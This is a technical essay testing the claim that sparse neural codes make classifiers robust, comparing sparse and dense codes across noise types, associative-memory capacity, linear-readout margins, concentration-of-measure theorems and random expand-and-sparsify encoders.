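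This works even for vectors that are unusually close. In one of his examples, A and B differ at only 2,500 positions and noise flips a third of A's bits. The noisy vector is on average 3,333 bits from A and 4,166 from B. If two vectors differ in a share d of their positions and noise flips a share e of one vector's bits, the average distance between them becomes d + e − 2de. This is larger than d whenever d is below one half, because the vectors then agree at most positions, and flipping a bit where they agree moves them further apart.

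An adversary can pick one of the few directions that lead toward another vector. Kanerva points out that a vector halfway between two unrelated vectors is closely related to both. Reaching that midpoint from A takes about 2,500 flips, fewer than the 3,333 random flips after which A is still easily recognized. Dense codes, like sparse ones, therefore tolerate more random flips than targeted ones.

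Hyperdimensional computing means calculating with long random vectors like these. Each new object gets its own random vector, and an "item memory" stores it and later replaces noisy copies with the nearest stored vector. Adding vectors and thresholding the sum gives a vector that can represent the set, because it stays similar to every member. Multiplying two binary vectors means writing a one wherever they differ (exclusive-or), which can link a value to its role. *Vector Symbolic Architectures as a Computing Framework for Emerging Hardware* (2021) proposes such operations as a layer between algorithms and new hardware, including neuromorphic chips.

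Kanerva's multiplication needs dense vectors. The distance between a vector X and its product with A equals the number of ones in A. For a dense A, that is about 5,000, so the product looks unrelated to X, as Kanerva wants. If A had 200 ones, the product would differ from X in only 200 bits. Some versions of hyperdimensional computing use sparse vectors, but they need other ways to combine them.

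### Why dense matches looked likely

Ahmad and Scheinkman conclude instead that robust matching needs both sparseness and high dimensionality, because dense vectors kept setting off their 24-unit detector no matter how large n was.

The threshold of 12 is the overlap expected by chance when half of all units are active. Raising n doesn't change this, because the detector still samples only 24 units.

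If the threshold is suited to the density, however, a false match can be less likely with a dense code than with a sparse one. Suppose a detector stores all 5,000 active units of a dense code. A random dense code shares 2,500 of them on average, with a standard deviation of 25, so we could set θ at 3,750, halfway between chance and a perfect match. The chance of a false match is then about 10^-570. For a detector that stores all 200 active units of a sparse code and has θ = 100, the chance is 5 × 10^-125.

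The same applies to their second simulation, in which the active units have graded values. The stored vector has 32 non-zero weights, and the threshold is half the score the vector would get on average when compared with itself. For an input with half its units active, this threshold is two standard deviations above the mean score, so about 2 per cent of random inputs should pass it whatever n is. With 320 weights instead of 32, fewer than one in a billion would pass.

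The comparison does show that dense codes need more connections. With 200 of 10,000 units active, a detector with 24 stored units and θ = 12 gives a false match about six times in 10^15. On dense codes, a detector with its threshold set at three-quarters of its stored units needs about 230 of them to match that rate. It can lose only a quarter of those units before it fails, whereas the sparse detector can lose half.

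### Three kinds of noise

Whether the dense or the sparse code is more robust depends on what the noise does. In the next table, the readout picks the stored code with the largest overlap, and a million other random codes are stored alongside the correct one. For random changes, the table gives the largest amount that keeps the risk of confusion at about 1 per cent or less. For deliberately chosen changes, it gives the number that produces a tie with the nearest other code.

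| Kind of change | 200 of 10,000 active | 5,000 of 10,000 active |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit flips with the same probability | 36% of all units | 46% of all units |
| Random active units fall silent | 195 (97.5% of active units) | 4,973 (99.5%) |
| An adversary silences active units | 184 (92%) | about 2,380 (48%) |
| Random swaps | 180 (90%) | about 2,360 (47%) |
| Swaps chosen by an adversary | 92 (46%) | about 1,190 (24%) |

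When every unit is equally likely to flip, the dense code resists errors better than the sparse one. Only the positions where two codes differ can affect the choice between them, and the readout errs when at least half of those positions flip. Two dense codes differ at about 5,000 positions and two sparse ones at 392. With 5,000 positions, the share that flips stays very close to the flip probability, so an error becomes likely only when that probability is close to one half.

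The sparse code's 36 per cent is still surprisingly high. At that level, noise turns on about 3,500 silent units and leaves only 128 of the original 200 active. The correct code still has the largest overlap with the noisy pattern, because each of the other codes has only about 73 of its units active. But this only helps if the readout compares overlaps. A detector with a fixed threshold could fire too often as background activity rises, and an encoder that keeps exactly 200 units active would never pass on such a pattern.

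Both codes tolerate the random failure of active units well. The sparse code needs only five surviving units, as calculated earlier. The dense code needs 27, because each surviving unit has an even chance of also being active in a given rival. But the dense code starts with 25 times as many active units, so it can lose a slightly larger share of them.

The result reverses when detectors have fixed thresholds. The sparse detector with θ = 100 keeps responding until more than half of its 200 units have failed, while the dense one with θ = 3,750 stops once more than a quarter have. A dense detector needs a high threshold because unrelated codes activate half of its stored units. This comparison, which favours sparsity, seems the more relevant one for a brain that recognises patterns with simple threshold detectors and loses cells at random.

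The sparse code does best when noise is limited to a given share of the active units. If half of a sparse code's active units are replaced at random, it still shares 100 units with the original, while an unrelated code shares about four. A dense code with half its active units replaced shares no more with the original than an unrelated code does. The sparse code has the same twofold advantage when the swaps are chosen rather than random, 46 per cent against 24.

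In absolute numbers, however, the same row gives 92 swaps for the sparse code and 1,190 for the dense one. The sparse code is therefore the easier target for an adversary limited to a fixed number of changes, while the dense code is easier for one limited to a fixed share of the active units. Which limit is realistic depends on the encoder, because it determines how many units a change to the input can flip.

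### Connections, unions and energy

Sparsity has practical advantages that Hamming distance does not measure. The clearest is that a detector needs only a few connections, because the few units it reads are nearly always inactive unless its pattern is present. Graham and Willshaw (1994), in *Capacity and Information Efficiency of a Brain-like Associative Net*, found something similar in a whole memory network, which used its connections most efficiently for moderately sparse patterns when only about 10 per cent of the possible connections existed.

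Sparse codes also let one detector easily store several patterns as their union. Twenty random codes with 200 active units each cover about a third of the 10,000 units, and an unrelated code has practically no chance of lying entirely inside that third. Twenty dense codes cover nearly all the units, so more than 99 per cent of random dense codes would be mistaken for members. Dense vectors can also represent sets by Kanerva's method of adding and thresholding. The majority vote of 21 dense vectors differs from each member at about 4,120 positions, well below the 5,000 expected for an unrelated vector. But a detector has to compare a large part of the vector to distinguish members from unrelated vectors.

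Energy limits also favour sparse codes, at least in brains. Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert (2026) review estimates of the energy used by neural activity in *Binary Sparse Codes*. In 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin calculated that the brain's energy supply could support at most about 15 per cent of neurons being active at once. In 2003, Peter Lennie put the limit for sustained activity in the cortex well below 1 per cent. Under either estimate, the cortex could not have half its neurons active at once. Hawkins's figure of 2 per cent is well below the first limit but above the second if the activity is sustained.

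### Storage capacity

The strongest mathematical case for sparsity comes from memory research and concerns how many patterns a network can hold. *Non-Holographic Associative Memory* (Willshaw, Buneman and Longuet-Higgins, 1969) proposed the associative net, a very simple network for storing pairs of patterns. *Models of Distributed Associative Memory* (Willshaw, 1971) analysed it in detail.

The net is a grid of N input lines crossing N output lines, with a switch at every crossing. To store a pair of patterns, you activate M input lines for the first and M output lines for the second, and permanently turn on every switch where two active lines cross. To recall the second pattern, you activate the input lines of the first. An output line fires if it receives pulses from all M of them through switches that are on.

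Every correct line fires, because storing the pair turned on all its switches. The danger is a wrong line that has M switches on by accident. After R pairs, the share of switches that are on is

p = 1 − e^(−RM²/N²)

and a wrong line fires with probability of about p^M. Willshaw allows one wrong line per recall on average, so N × p^M = 1. Under that condition, the stored information is greatest when half the switches are on. Setting p = ½ gives

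M = log₂ N  and  R = (N/M)² × ln 2

The number of active lines should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the network's size. In a very large net, each switch then holds up to 0.69 bits, out of a theoretical maximum of one. Ramos and colleagues credit this logarithmic condition to Günther Palm's 1980 work, but it is already in Willshaw's thesis.

For N = 10,000, the best M is about 13. The table compares this with the running example and with dense patterns. Willshaw's formula treats the switches on a line as independent, which is too optimistic for larger M, so the last two rows include a correction.

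| Active units per pattern | Pairs the net can store | Bits per switch | Chosen swaps that turn one pattern into a typical other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | about 400,000 | 0.55 | 7 |
| 200 | about 7,000 | 0.10 | 99 |
| 5,000 | about 12 | 0.001 | 1,251 |

Here "turn into" means that the damaged pattern overlaps more with the other pattern than with its own. In the table, higher capacity comes with lower resistance to an adversary. Storing as many pairs as possible would require 13 active units, and seven well-chosen swaps would then be enough to turn one pattern into another. Using 200 active units, as Hawkins does, increases the distance but loses most of the capacity.

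Tolerating random damage also reduces capacity. Willshaw calculated the best settings for a net with a million input lines and a million output lines. Undamaged, it works best with 17 active lines per pattern and stores about two billion pairs. If half of the switches that should be on have failed at random, it needs 84 active lines per pattern and can store only 39 million pairs.

He also tested faulty cues and found that extra pulses do more harm than missing ones. When a cue contained 90 per cent of the correct pulses but half of its pulses were wrong, the net could store at most 0.11 bits per switch. When half the correct pulses were missing but only a tenth of those present were wrong, it could store up to 0.17.

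Dense patterns fail almost completely partly because the switches can only turn on. Memories with graded connections can hold dense patterns. In *Capacity for Patterns and Sequences in Kanerva's SDM*, Keeler compared Kanerva's sparse distributed memory with Hopfield networks. He calculated that the total information stored is proportional to the number of connections, with the same constant for both. Sparse patterns therefore suit a memory made of simple switches, but high capacity does not require them.

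## What margin does the distance between codes give a classifier?

A linear readout that correctly labels two typical codes from the running example can have a margin of 196 flips or one flip, depending on the weights it learned. All counts in this section assume that the adversary can change units of the code directly, rather than by altering the input image.

### Counting flips for a linear readout

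A linear readout that chooses between two labels computes a score

f(s) = u₁s₁ + u₂s₂ + … + uₙsₙ + b

where sᵢ is the value of unit i (zero or one), uᵢ is its weight and b is a constant. It returns "A" if the score is positive and "B" if it is negative.

Flipping unit i moves the score up or down by the size of uᵢ. If the score is positive, an adversary can lower it in two ways: by turning off an active unit with a positive weight, or by turning on an inactive unit with a negative weight. These effects simply add up. To find the fewest flips that reach the boundary, you sort the useful weights by size and add them from the largest down until the total reaches f(s). No single flip can do more than the largest weight allows, so

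number of flips ≥ |f(s)| / max |uᵢ|

With more than two labels, the difference between any two scores has the same form, so the margin is the smallest count over all the rival labels.

Here are two readouts for the same pair of codes, A and B, which share four of their 200 active units.

| | Equal weights | Five units |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | +1 on the 196 units active only in A, −1 on the 196 active only in B | +1 on five of the units active only in A |
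| Constant b | 0 | −2.5 |
| Score of A | 196 | 2.5 |
| Score of B | −196 | −2.5 |
| Flips to reach or cross the boundary | 196 | 3 |
| Euclidean margin | 9.9 | 1.1 |

These readouts would score almost the same on an ordinary accuracy test. If noise turns off a random tenth of A's active units, the five-unit readout still returns "A" more than 99 per cent of the time, but an adversary can make it return "B" by turning off three of the five units.

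No readout can give both codes a larger margin than the equal weights do. Turning A into B takes 392 flips, and the label has to change during those flips, so a larger margin for A means a smaller one for B.

Whether training finds the equal weights depends on how it penalises the weights. Suppose training must give A a score of at least 1 and B a score of at most −1. Many training methods also penalise the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 0.01 for the equal weights and 0.8 for the five units, so this penalty strongly favours the wide margin. Some methods instead penalise the sum of the absolute weights, often to get a readout that uses few units. That sum is 2 for both readouts, so this penalty favours neither.

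The last row of the table uses Euclidean (straight-line) distance, which is how machine-learning texts usually measure margins. Two binary codes that differ at h positions are √h apart, so A and B are √392, or 19.8, apart. The equal weights put the boundary halfway between them, 9.9 from each. Since k flips move a code by √k, crossing a margin of γ takes at least γ² flips.

For the equal weights, the Euclidean margin guarantees only 98 flips, half the true number, because the nearest point on the boundary is the midpoint between A and B. At that point 392 units have the value one half, so it is not a binary code. The Euclidean margins of the two readouts also differ by a factor of only nine, while their flip counts differ by a factor of 65. A readout can therefore have a reasonably large Euclidean margin and still misclassify a code after a few flips.

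### Classes made of many codes

A label such as "monkey" covers many pictures, and therefore many codes. The closest pair of codes with different labels limits the margin. If each of two classes contains 100 random codes, the closest such pair probably shares about 13 units. The two codes then differ at 374 positions, which limits the margin to 187 flips.

A readout that looks up the nearest stored code comes close to this limit, but a linear readout does not, because the same weights have to classify all 200 codes. The simplest weight for each unit is the number of codes in the first class that contain it minus the number in the second class that do. A stored code then typically scores 196, however many codes there are, but the weights become uneven. With 100 codes per class, a few units have weights of seven or eight, and the adversary changes those units first.

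Replacing every weight with its sign (+1, 0 or −1) helps a lot. Each unit then counts as one vote for the class in which it is more common.

| Random codes per class | Flips needed, weights from counts | Flips needed, weights cut to their sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 196 |
| 10 | about 90 | about 165 |
| 100 | about 30 | about 80 |
| 1,000 | about 10 | about 25 |

These figures are for a typical stored code. In the last row, both readouts mislabel between 1 and 4 per cent of their stored codes even without interference.

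The codes in the last row are as far apart as Hawkins's argument requires. Any two of the 2,000 differ in more than 180 of their 200 active units, yet an adversary still needs only 10 or 25 flips. Random codes are a hard case for a linear readout because codes with the same label have no units in common for it to rely on, and learned codes might do better. But for the random codes that the argument starts from, step 3 fails with a linear readout once the classes are large.

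### Errors are never far away if every code gets a label

A more general result applies to any classifier, linear or not, that makes some mistakes. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) considers vectors of n bits, each equally likely to be zero or one. If a classifier mislabels 1 per cent of these vectors, changing about 1.17√n bits per vector is enough to turn half of all vectors into mislabelled ones, and changing about 2.34√n is enough for 99 per cent. For n = 10,000, that is about 117 and 234 bits.

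The number of ones in a random 10,000-bit vector averages 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so about 1 per cent of vectors have 4,884 ones or fewer. Suppose the classifier errs on all of these. Half of all vectors have 5,000 ones or fewer, and turning off at most 116 ones moves any of them into the error region. An error region of the same size but another shape would have at least as many vectors within 116 bit flips, by a theorem about Hamming distance that Diochnos and colleagues use in their proof.

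Mathematicians call this phenomenon concentration of measure. In a space with many dimensions, almost every point lies close to any set that is not extremely small.

Diochnos and colleagues count an altered vector as an error only if the classifier's label is wrong for the altered vector, whereas many other researchers count any change of label. The two counts can differ greatly, as Diochnos and colleagues found with 100-bit vectors and a learner that had to discover which bits must all be one for a "yes". When the true rule involved 20 or more bits, the learner almost never saw a positive example and kept its initial rule, which required all 100 bits to be one. Changing its answer took about 50 flips on average, but causing a real mistake took only about half as many flips as the true rule had bits, or ten for a 20-bit rule. The distinction matters for codes too, because an adversary who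 makes 196 swaps has turned A into B, and "B" is then the right answer.

### The same result for sparse codes

For codes with exactly 200 of 10,000 units active, the distances are even shorter. For any set that contains 1 per cent of all such codes, let D be the number of swaps from a random code to the nearest member of the set. If we draw the code's 200 active units one at a time, replacing any one of them changes D by at most one.

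A standard tool for such quantities is McDiarmid's inequality, which *Improved Gilbert-Varshamov bounds for hopping cyclic codes and optical orthogonal codes* (2023) states for independent draws. With 200 draws that each change D by at most one, it gives

P(D ≤ mean − t) ≤ e^(−2t²/200)

and the same bound for values above the mean. The calculation then takes two steps.

1. D is zero for codes in the set, which has a probability of 1 per cent. Zero lies below the mean by exactly the mean, so 0.01 ≤ e^(−mean²/100). The mean is therefore at most √(100 × ln 100), or 21.5 swaps.
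2. The chance that D exceeds its mean by 8.3 or more is at most one half, and the chance that it exceeds it by 21.5 or more is at most 1 per cent.

Adding these up, at least half of all codes lie within 30 swaps of the set, and 99 per cent lie within 43.

The argument still has a gap, because no unit can come up twice and so the draws are not independent. *Anticoncentration for subgraph statistics* (2018) deals with a similar problem by coupling, which means comparing two random draws made to agree as far as possible. Suppose two runs match except that the first draws unit 5 where the second draws unit 9. If unit 9 comes up later in the first run, the coupling makes unit 5 come up at the same point in the second. The finished codes then differ by at most one swap, so the expected value of D differs by at most one. The proof of the inequality needs only this bound, so the figures of 30 and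 43 still hold.

Sambale and Sinulis (2020), in *Concentration inequalities on the multislice and for sampling without replacement*, proved a general inequality for draws of this kind, but its constant is less favourable here, so it guarantees only 83 swaps for half of the codes and 120 for 99 per cent.

The true distances could well be shorter than 30 and 43. Slightly more than 1 per cent of all codes have at least 116 of their 200 active units in the first half of the 10,000 units. Half of all codes have at least 100 active units there, so they lie within 16 swaps of this set, and 99 per cent lie within 32 swaps. *An approximate isoperimetric inequality for r-sets* (Christofides, Ellis and Keevash, 2012) discusses a long-standing conjecture that sets of this type, defined by how many active units fall in a fixed block, have the fewest neighbours for their size. The paper proves an approximate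 version, which has the right form, but its constant makes it too weak to give a useful number for codes of this size.

If a readout must label every code and mislabels 1 per cent of them, at least half of all codes are within 30 swaps of a mislabelled one, and perhaps within 16, compared with Hawkins's figure of 100.

### Finding the errors

An adversary cannot use a nearby error without finding it. Random search does not work, because nearly all the codes within 30 swaps of a given one may be labelled correctly. This gives some reason to hope that nearby errors are too hard to compute.

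Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, showed that this hope fails whenever the coordinates are independent, even if they are not equally likely to be zero or one. This includes codes in which each unit is independently active with a probability of 2 per cent. If the classifier has a constant error rate, an attack can find errors in polynomial time by changing a number of coordinates proportional to √n. The attack only needs to draw random inputs and check whether the classifier labels an input correctly, so it works without access to the classifier's internals.

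*Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) extended this to much rarer errors. Its algorithm goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, it estimates how much a change would raise the chance of ending up in the error region, given the values already settled, and makes the change if the effect is large enough. If errors have probability ε, the algorithm reaches an error from all but a share δ of starting points with a number of changes proportional to √(n × ln(1/(εδ))). No method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The paper also proved that an attack needs exponentially many queries if it chooses them all before seeing any answers.

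### Detectors that can answer "no match"

If a million detectors each store a full code and have a threshold of 100, an unrelated code is about 84 swaps away from triggering even the nearest one. This seems at first to contradict concentration of measure, which implies that every set is within 30 swaps of half the codes.

The theorem concerns sets that hold 1 per cent of all codes, whereas a million detectors together respond to at most 5 × 10^-119 of all codes. For a set that small, the same calculation guarantees only that half of all codes lie within 173 swaps of it, which is too many to count as a small perturbation. The detectors are hard to trigger because they leave nearly all codes unclassified.

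A two-label readout has no such empty space, because it assigns each of the 10^424 codes to "monkey" or "airplane", including the vast majority that correspond to no picture. Most codes are near the boundary between the two labels.

Allowing the answer "no match" also lets a defender choose between two kinds of failure. Suppose that A and B each have a detector, and the adversary swaps A's units for B's. With a threshold of 100, B's detector starts to respond after 96 swaps, while A's is still responding. With a threshold of 150, A's detector stops responding after 51 swaps and B's does not start until the 146th, so the system gives no answer in between. At the higher threshold, the adversary can cause a refusal with about half as many swaps as before, but needs about 50 more to cause a wrong answer. The higher threshold is a good choice if a person can check the refusals, but a poor one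 if the system must always act.

"No match" is sometimes the correct answer. Diochnos and colleagues mention adversarial images so confusing that people with little time to look at them might well answer "I do not know".

Hawkins pictures two regions with a boundary between them, which leaves out the answer "no match". He and Ahmad calculated the protection for detectors, which can give that answer. It does not carry over to an ordinary classifier that takes the same codes but must assign a label every time.

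### Real data are not spread evenly

The obvious objection to all these theorems is that real inputs are nothing like random bits. Diochnos and colleagues concede that their bounds do not cover images or voices. In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) add that natural pictures of cats may be a tiny fraction of all the inputs that a network would label "cat". If these pictures lie far from the boundary of that region, it does not matter that most points in the region are near its edge.

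In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tried to measure how concentrated real images are, meaning how small the neighbourhood of an error region can be if the region must contain, say, 5 per cent of the images. They drew boxes around the densest groups of similar images and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. Then they counted how many test images could reach that region if every pixel could change by a fixed amount.

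They used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For comparison, they took published results for networks that Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained to resist attacks. The "images at risk" are those already in the region and those that an allowed change can move into it. For the trained networks, the column gives the measured success rate of attacks.

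| Images and largest change per pixel | Source of errors | Errors on unaltered images | Images at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 of the full range | Constructed error region | 1.35% | 8.28% |
| MNIST, 0.3 of the full range | Trained network | 1.20% | 10.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 of the full range | Constructed error region | 14.22% | 29.21% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 of the full range | Trained network | 12.70% | 52.96% |

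A modest error rate grows to nearly 100 per cent for uniform random bits, but it grew much less on these images. On the digits, the trained network was close to what the constructed region suggests is possible. On the photographs, the network was vulnerable on almost twice as many images as the region suggests, and concentration of measure cannot explain the difference. The gap was larger still with straight-line distance. An error region on MNIST grew only from 1.08 to 2.12 per cent, whereas attacks on the best network available for comparison succeeded on 20 per cent of the images.

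Mahloujifar and colleagues conclude that concentration is not the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable, and that the impossibility theorems are no reason to give up on finding better ones. They acknowledge that a learning algorithm might never find a classifier whose errors fall in regions like the ones they found.

They also measured changes to pixels, not to codes. If trained sparse codes are clustered in the way images are, the figures of 30 and 43 swaps would be too pessimistic for them. A similar measurement on the codes of a trained network, with swaps as the distance, would show by how much. But the objection that real data are not uniform also weakens Hawkins's own argument that the classes stay apart, because that argument starts from codes drawn uniformly at random.

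### A few coordinates changed by a lot

Shamir and colleagues explain adversarial examples without assuming anything about how the inputs are distributed. Like Hamming distance, their measure counts changed coordinates, but it counts them in the network's input, where they may be pixels, and lets each one change by any amount. They conclude that if a network distinguishes m classes, changing about m coordinates should be enough to make it assign any input to any class the attacker chooses.

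Their argument applies to networks built from piecewise linear parts, which include most image classifiers. Such a network turns an input into m confidence values, one for each class. For example, it might label one input x as "7" and another input y as "3".

1. Move in a straight line from x to y. The m confidence values trace a path made of straight segments, from those of x to those of y.
2. Go back to x and freeze all its coordinates except m of them.
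3. Close to x, the network acts as a linear map from those m coordinates to the m confidence values. Such a map can nearly always be inverted, so there is a way to change the m coordinates that makes the confidence values follow the path.
4. Continue segment by segment, always changing the same m coordinates, until the confidence values equal those of y.

The coordinates may have changed thousands of times, but only m of them differ from x at the end. In practice, the path can get stuck where one linear piece meets the next, and letting one extra coordinate change is enough to get past that point.

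Shamir and colleagues tested this on a small network that recognised handwritten digits with 95.72 per cent accuracy. With ten classes, they expected to need to change 11 of the 784 pixels. By changing only the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images, they made the network classify a "7" as each of the other digits. They found no way to do this with ten pixels. Rejecting low-confidence inputs would not have helped, because the "7" altered to be classified as a "3" has exactly the confidence values of a genuine "3".

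The argument does not apply to flips in a binary code because it needs coordinates that can take any real value. Shamir and colleagues note that it does not directly apply even to ordinary images, whose pixels have a limited range. A binary unit has only two values, so an adversary who can change only 11 chosen units can reach at most 2,048 codes, far too few to steer ten confidence values along a path.

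The flip margin of a graded code, like those in Ahmad and Scheinkman's networks, depends on both how many units an input can switch on or off and how strongly it can drive each one. If the units' values have no upper limit, an adversary can defeat even the equal-weight readout by raising a single unit that is active only in B until it outweighs all the others. If a unit can reach ten times its usual value, 20 changes are enough, whereas the binary code required 196.

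## Does a small change of the input change only a few units?

In an encoder built from random weighted sums, changing the input so that it is still 99 per cent correlated with the original replaces about 27 of the 200 active units. Step 4 of Hawkins's argument holds only if that number is small. *Avoiding Catastrophe*, a paper on networks that learn several tasks, cites Ahmad, Hawkins and Scheinkman for the underlying claim that slight perturbations of the input are less likely to disturb a recogniser if the codes are sparse. But an adversary who alters a picture shifts the weighted sum of every unit at once, and the number of units that change then depends on how many were close to the threshold.

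### A random encoder

The simplest encoder to analyse gives each unit its own random weights. Each unit's drive is the weighted sum of the input values, and top-k selection activates the k units with the largest drives. *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations* (2020) describes this as a rough approximation of what happens in the sensory systems of several organisms. The encoder here has 10,000 units, of which 2 per cent become active.

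Suppose the weights are independent and normally distributed, and every input is scaled to length 1. The drives then follow a standard normal distribution, and the top 2 per cent are those above a threshold of t = 2.054. Let θ be the angle between the clean and the changed input, and let their correlation be ρ = cos θ. If a unit's drive was z before the change, afterwards it is

z′ = z cos θ + e sin θ

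where e is another standard normal number, independent of z. An active unit is lost if z was above t and z′ is below it.

A rough count takes three steps.

1. Near the threshold there are about 484 units per unit of drive (10,000 times the height of the normal curve at 2.054).
2. At ρ = 0.99 the angle is 8.1 degrees and sin θ is 0.141, so a typical drive moves up or down by about 0.14. Averaged over all units, counting upward moves as zero, the downward movement is 0.4 × 0.141, or 0.056.
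3. A unit is lost if its downward movement is larger than its distance above the threshold. The expected number of losses is therefore 484 × 0.056, or about 27.

The exact share of active units lost, for codes with a share a of their units active, is

share lost = e^(−t²/2) / (2πa) × ∫₀^θ e^(−(t²/2) tan²(x/2)) dx

For a code with half its units active, t is zero and the formula reduces to θ/π.

| Correlation | Angle | Lost, of 200 active | Share lost, 2% active | Share lost, 50% active |
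|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9999 | 0.8° | 3 | 1.4% | 0.45% |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 9 | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 27 | 14% | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 84 | 42% | 14% |
| 0.855 | 31° | 100 | 50% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 166 | 83% | 33% |
| 0 | 90° | 196 | 98% | 50% |

The encoder always keeps 200 units active, so whenever one unit turns off, another turns on. Hawkins's "100 cells" corresponds to rotating the input by 31 degrees.

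For photographs, attackers are often allowed to change each pixel by 8/255 of the full range. If a picture's pixels have a root-mean-square value of half that range, the change is about 6 per cent as long as the picture and replaces about 12 units. That is far fewer than 100, but far more than a careless reading of "small change in, small change out" would suggest.

### Why small changes cost so much

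When the angle is small, the number of lost units is proportional to it. The angle is roughly √(2(1 − ρ)), so the number of lost units grows with the square root of the drop in correlation, 1 − ρ. If that drop shrinks by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001, the number of lost units falls only by a factor of ten, from 27 to about three.

This happens because the encoder does not keep the units' drives away from its threshold. There are 484 units per unit of drive, so the drives of the weakest active unit and the strongest inactive one typically differ by only 0.002. Even a very small perturbation can therefore change which units are active.

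A high threshold makes the problem worse because the normal curve falls off steeply in its tail, so most units that pass the threshold do so only narrowly. With 2 per cent of units active, the average active unit is 0.37 above the threshold, compared with 0.80 when half are active.

| Share of units active | Share lost at correlation 0.99 | Angle at which half are lost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5% | 90° |
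| 10% | 9.9% | 43° |
| 2% | 14% | 31° |
| 0.2% | 18% | 24° |

Sparse codes had a twofold advantage when changes were counted as a share of the active units, but the random encoder more than cancels it. At a correlation of 0.99, the sparse code loses three times as large a share of its active units as the dense code does.

All of this assumes that the change doesn't depend on the weights. An adversary who knows the weights can replace more units with a change of the same length by moving the input in the direction opposite to the sum of the active units' weights, which lowers all 200 drives together. If the input has 784 values, like an MNIST digit, this replaces about 70 units instead of 27 at a correlation of 0.99. A better-chosen direction might replace more.

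### The encoder preserves the order of distances

For inputs chosen independently of the weights, the expected overlap of two codes depends only on the angle between the inputs, and it increases as the angle shrinks. So apart from chance fluctuations of a few units, the stored code with the largest overlap belongs to the stored input at the smallest angle, and a readout that looks up the nearest code returns the same label as one that looks up the nearest input directly.

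Two inputs at right angles to each other have codes that share about four units, as in Hawkins's picture. If an adversary rotates the first input toward the second, the overlaps become equal at 45 degrees, where the changed code shares about 64 units with each of the original codes. A dense code and a direct comparison of the inputs also tie at 45 degrees, so all three methods give the same margin.

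At the tie, the sparse code has lost 136 units, whereas an adversary who could set units directly would need only 98 swaps. The difference comes from units that belong to neither code, which an adversary who can change only the input cannot avoid changing. But this does not make the attack harder, because the encoder makes all 136 changes in response to a single rotation of the input.

Hawkins's figure of four shared units holds only for uncorrelated inputs, and most pictures are correlated with one another. Two inputs with a correlation of 0.5 get codes that share 34 units, and two with a correlation of 0.9 get codes that share 116.

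A linear readout may still gain from the encoder, because a linear boundary in the code can correspond to a curved boundary in the input. Sinha and Tosh show in *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations* that a simple linear function of such a code can estimate the density of inputs around a point. This works only because nearby inputs share many units. Being able to represent more functions makes the encoder more useful, but it does not necessarily widen the margin.

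### The dilemma

An encoder could instead keep all its codes far apart by assigning a fresh random code to every possible input, much as Kanerva's item memory does for new objects. This would satisfy the premise about random codes exactly, but changing a single pixel would replace about 196 of the 200 active units.

Between these extremes, an encoder has to trade stability against separation. If two inputs have codes 196 swaps apart, changing one input into the other in small steps must produce at least 196 swaps in total. For inputs at right angles, that means at least 2.2 swaps per degree somewhere along the path. The random encoder starts at 3.4 swaps per degree, so there is limited room for improvement. An encoder that gave unrelated codes to inputs only 31 degrees apart would need at least 6.3 swaps per degree somewhere between them.

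The same reasoning limits the protection code distance can provide. Suppose an encoder never makes more than K swaps per degree, and two inputs D degrees apart get codes that are 196 swaps apart. Then K is at least 196/D. If the readout tolerates 98 swaps, the guaranteed margin is 98/K degrees, which is at most D/2, the margin a nearest-input classifier already has. Moving the codes further apart cannot raise that limit, because it also raises K.

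An encoder's code can still change more in some parts of the input space than in others. Ideally, it would stay nearly constant among pictures of monkeys and change quickly somewhere between monkeys and airplanes. That requires information about which inputs belong together, and random weights don't contain it.

### Noise in sparse expansions

Neuroscientists faced the same problem when they asked why many sensory systems send signals from a small population of neurons to a much larger, sparsely active one. In a lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, the theorist Haim Sompolinsky said a crucial question is whether random weights are good enough for this step or whether the weights must be learned.

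Babadi and Sompolinsky studied this question in *Sparseness and Expansion in Sensory Representations* (2014), using clustered inputs. Each cluster stands for one stimulus that matters to the animal, such as a particular smell, and the spread within a cluster stands for noise. Their calculations and simulations showed that random weights amplify the noise, and amplify it more as the expanded code becomes sparser.

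According to the formula for the random encoder, a small change of the input produces a proportionally larger change in the code. Measured by squared distance, an input that has a correlation of 0.99 with the original is 1 per cent as far from it as an unrelated input is. Its sparse code is 14 per cent as far from the original code as an unrelated code is, and a dense code would be 9 per cent as far.

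Babadi and Sompolinsky found a second problem, caused by the small input layer. Ten thousand units that receive the same few inputs cannot vary independently, so the codes of different stimuli overlap more than independent random codes would. For example, with only 100 input values, about one pair of random inputs in a thousand has a correlation of 0.3 or more by chance. At a correlation of 0.3, the random encoder's codes share about 17 units, while independently drawn codes share that many less than once in 400,000 pairs. So if the encoder has few input values, the hypergeometric tails that made large overlaps seem practically impossible don't apply, even to random inputs.

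With structured connections, where the synapses encoded the clusters, highly sparse codes reduced both the noise within each stimulus and the excess overlap between stimuli.

A small example shows how weights built from typical inputs can make a code more stable than random weights do. Suppose there are 100 classes, each with one typical input of 784 values and a random code of 200 units for that input. Each unit's weights are the sum of the typical inputs whose codes contain it, on average two. A new input has a correlation of only 0.5 with the typical input of its class and is otherwise random. The 200 units of that class receive a drive of about 0.5 and the others about zero, usually give or take 0.05. Top-k selection almost certainly picks all 200 correct units, whereas the fully random encoder would lose 166 of its 200.

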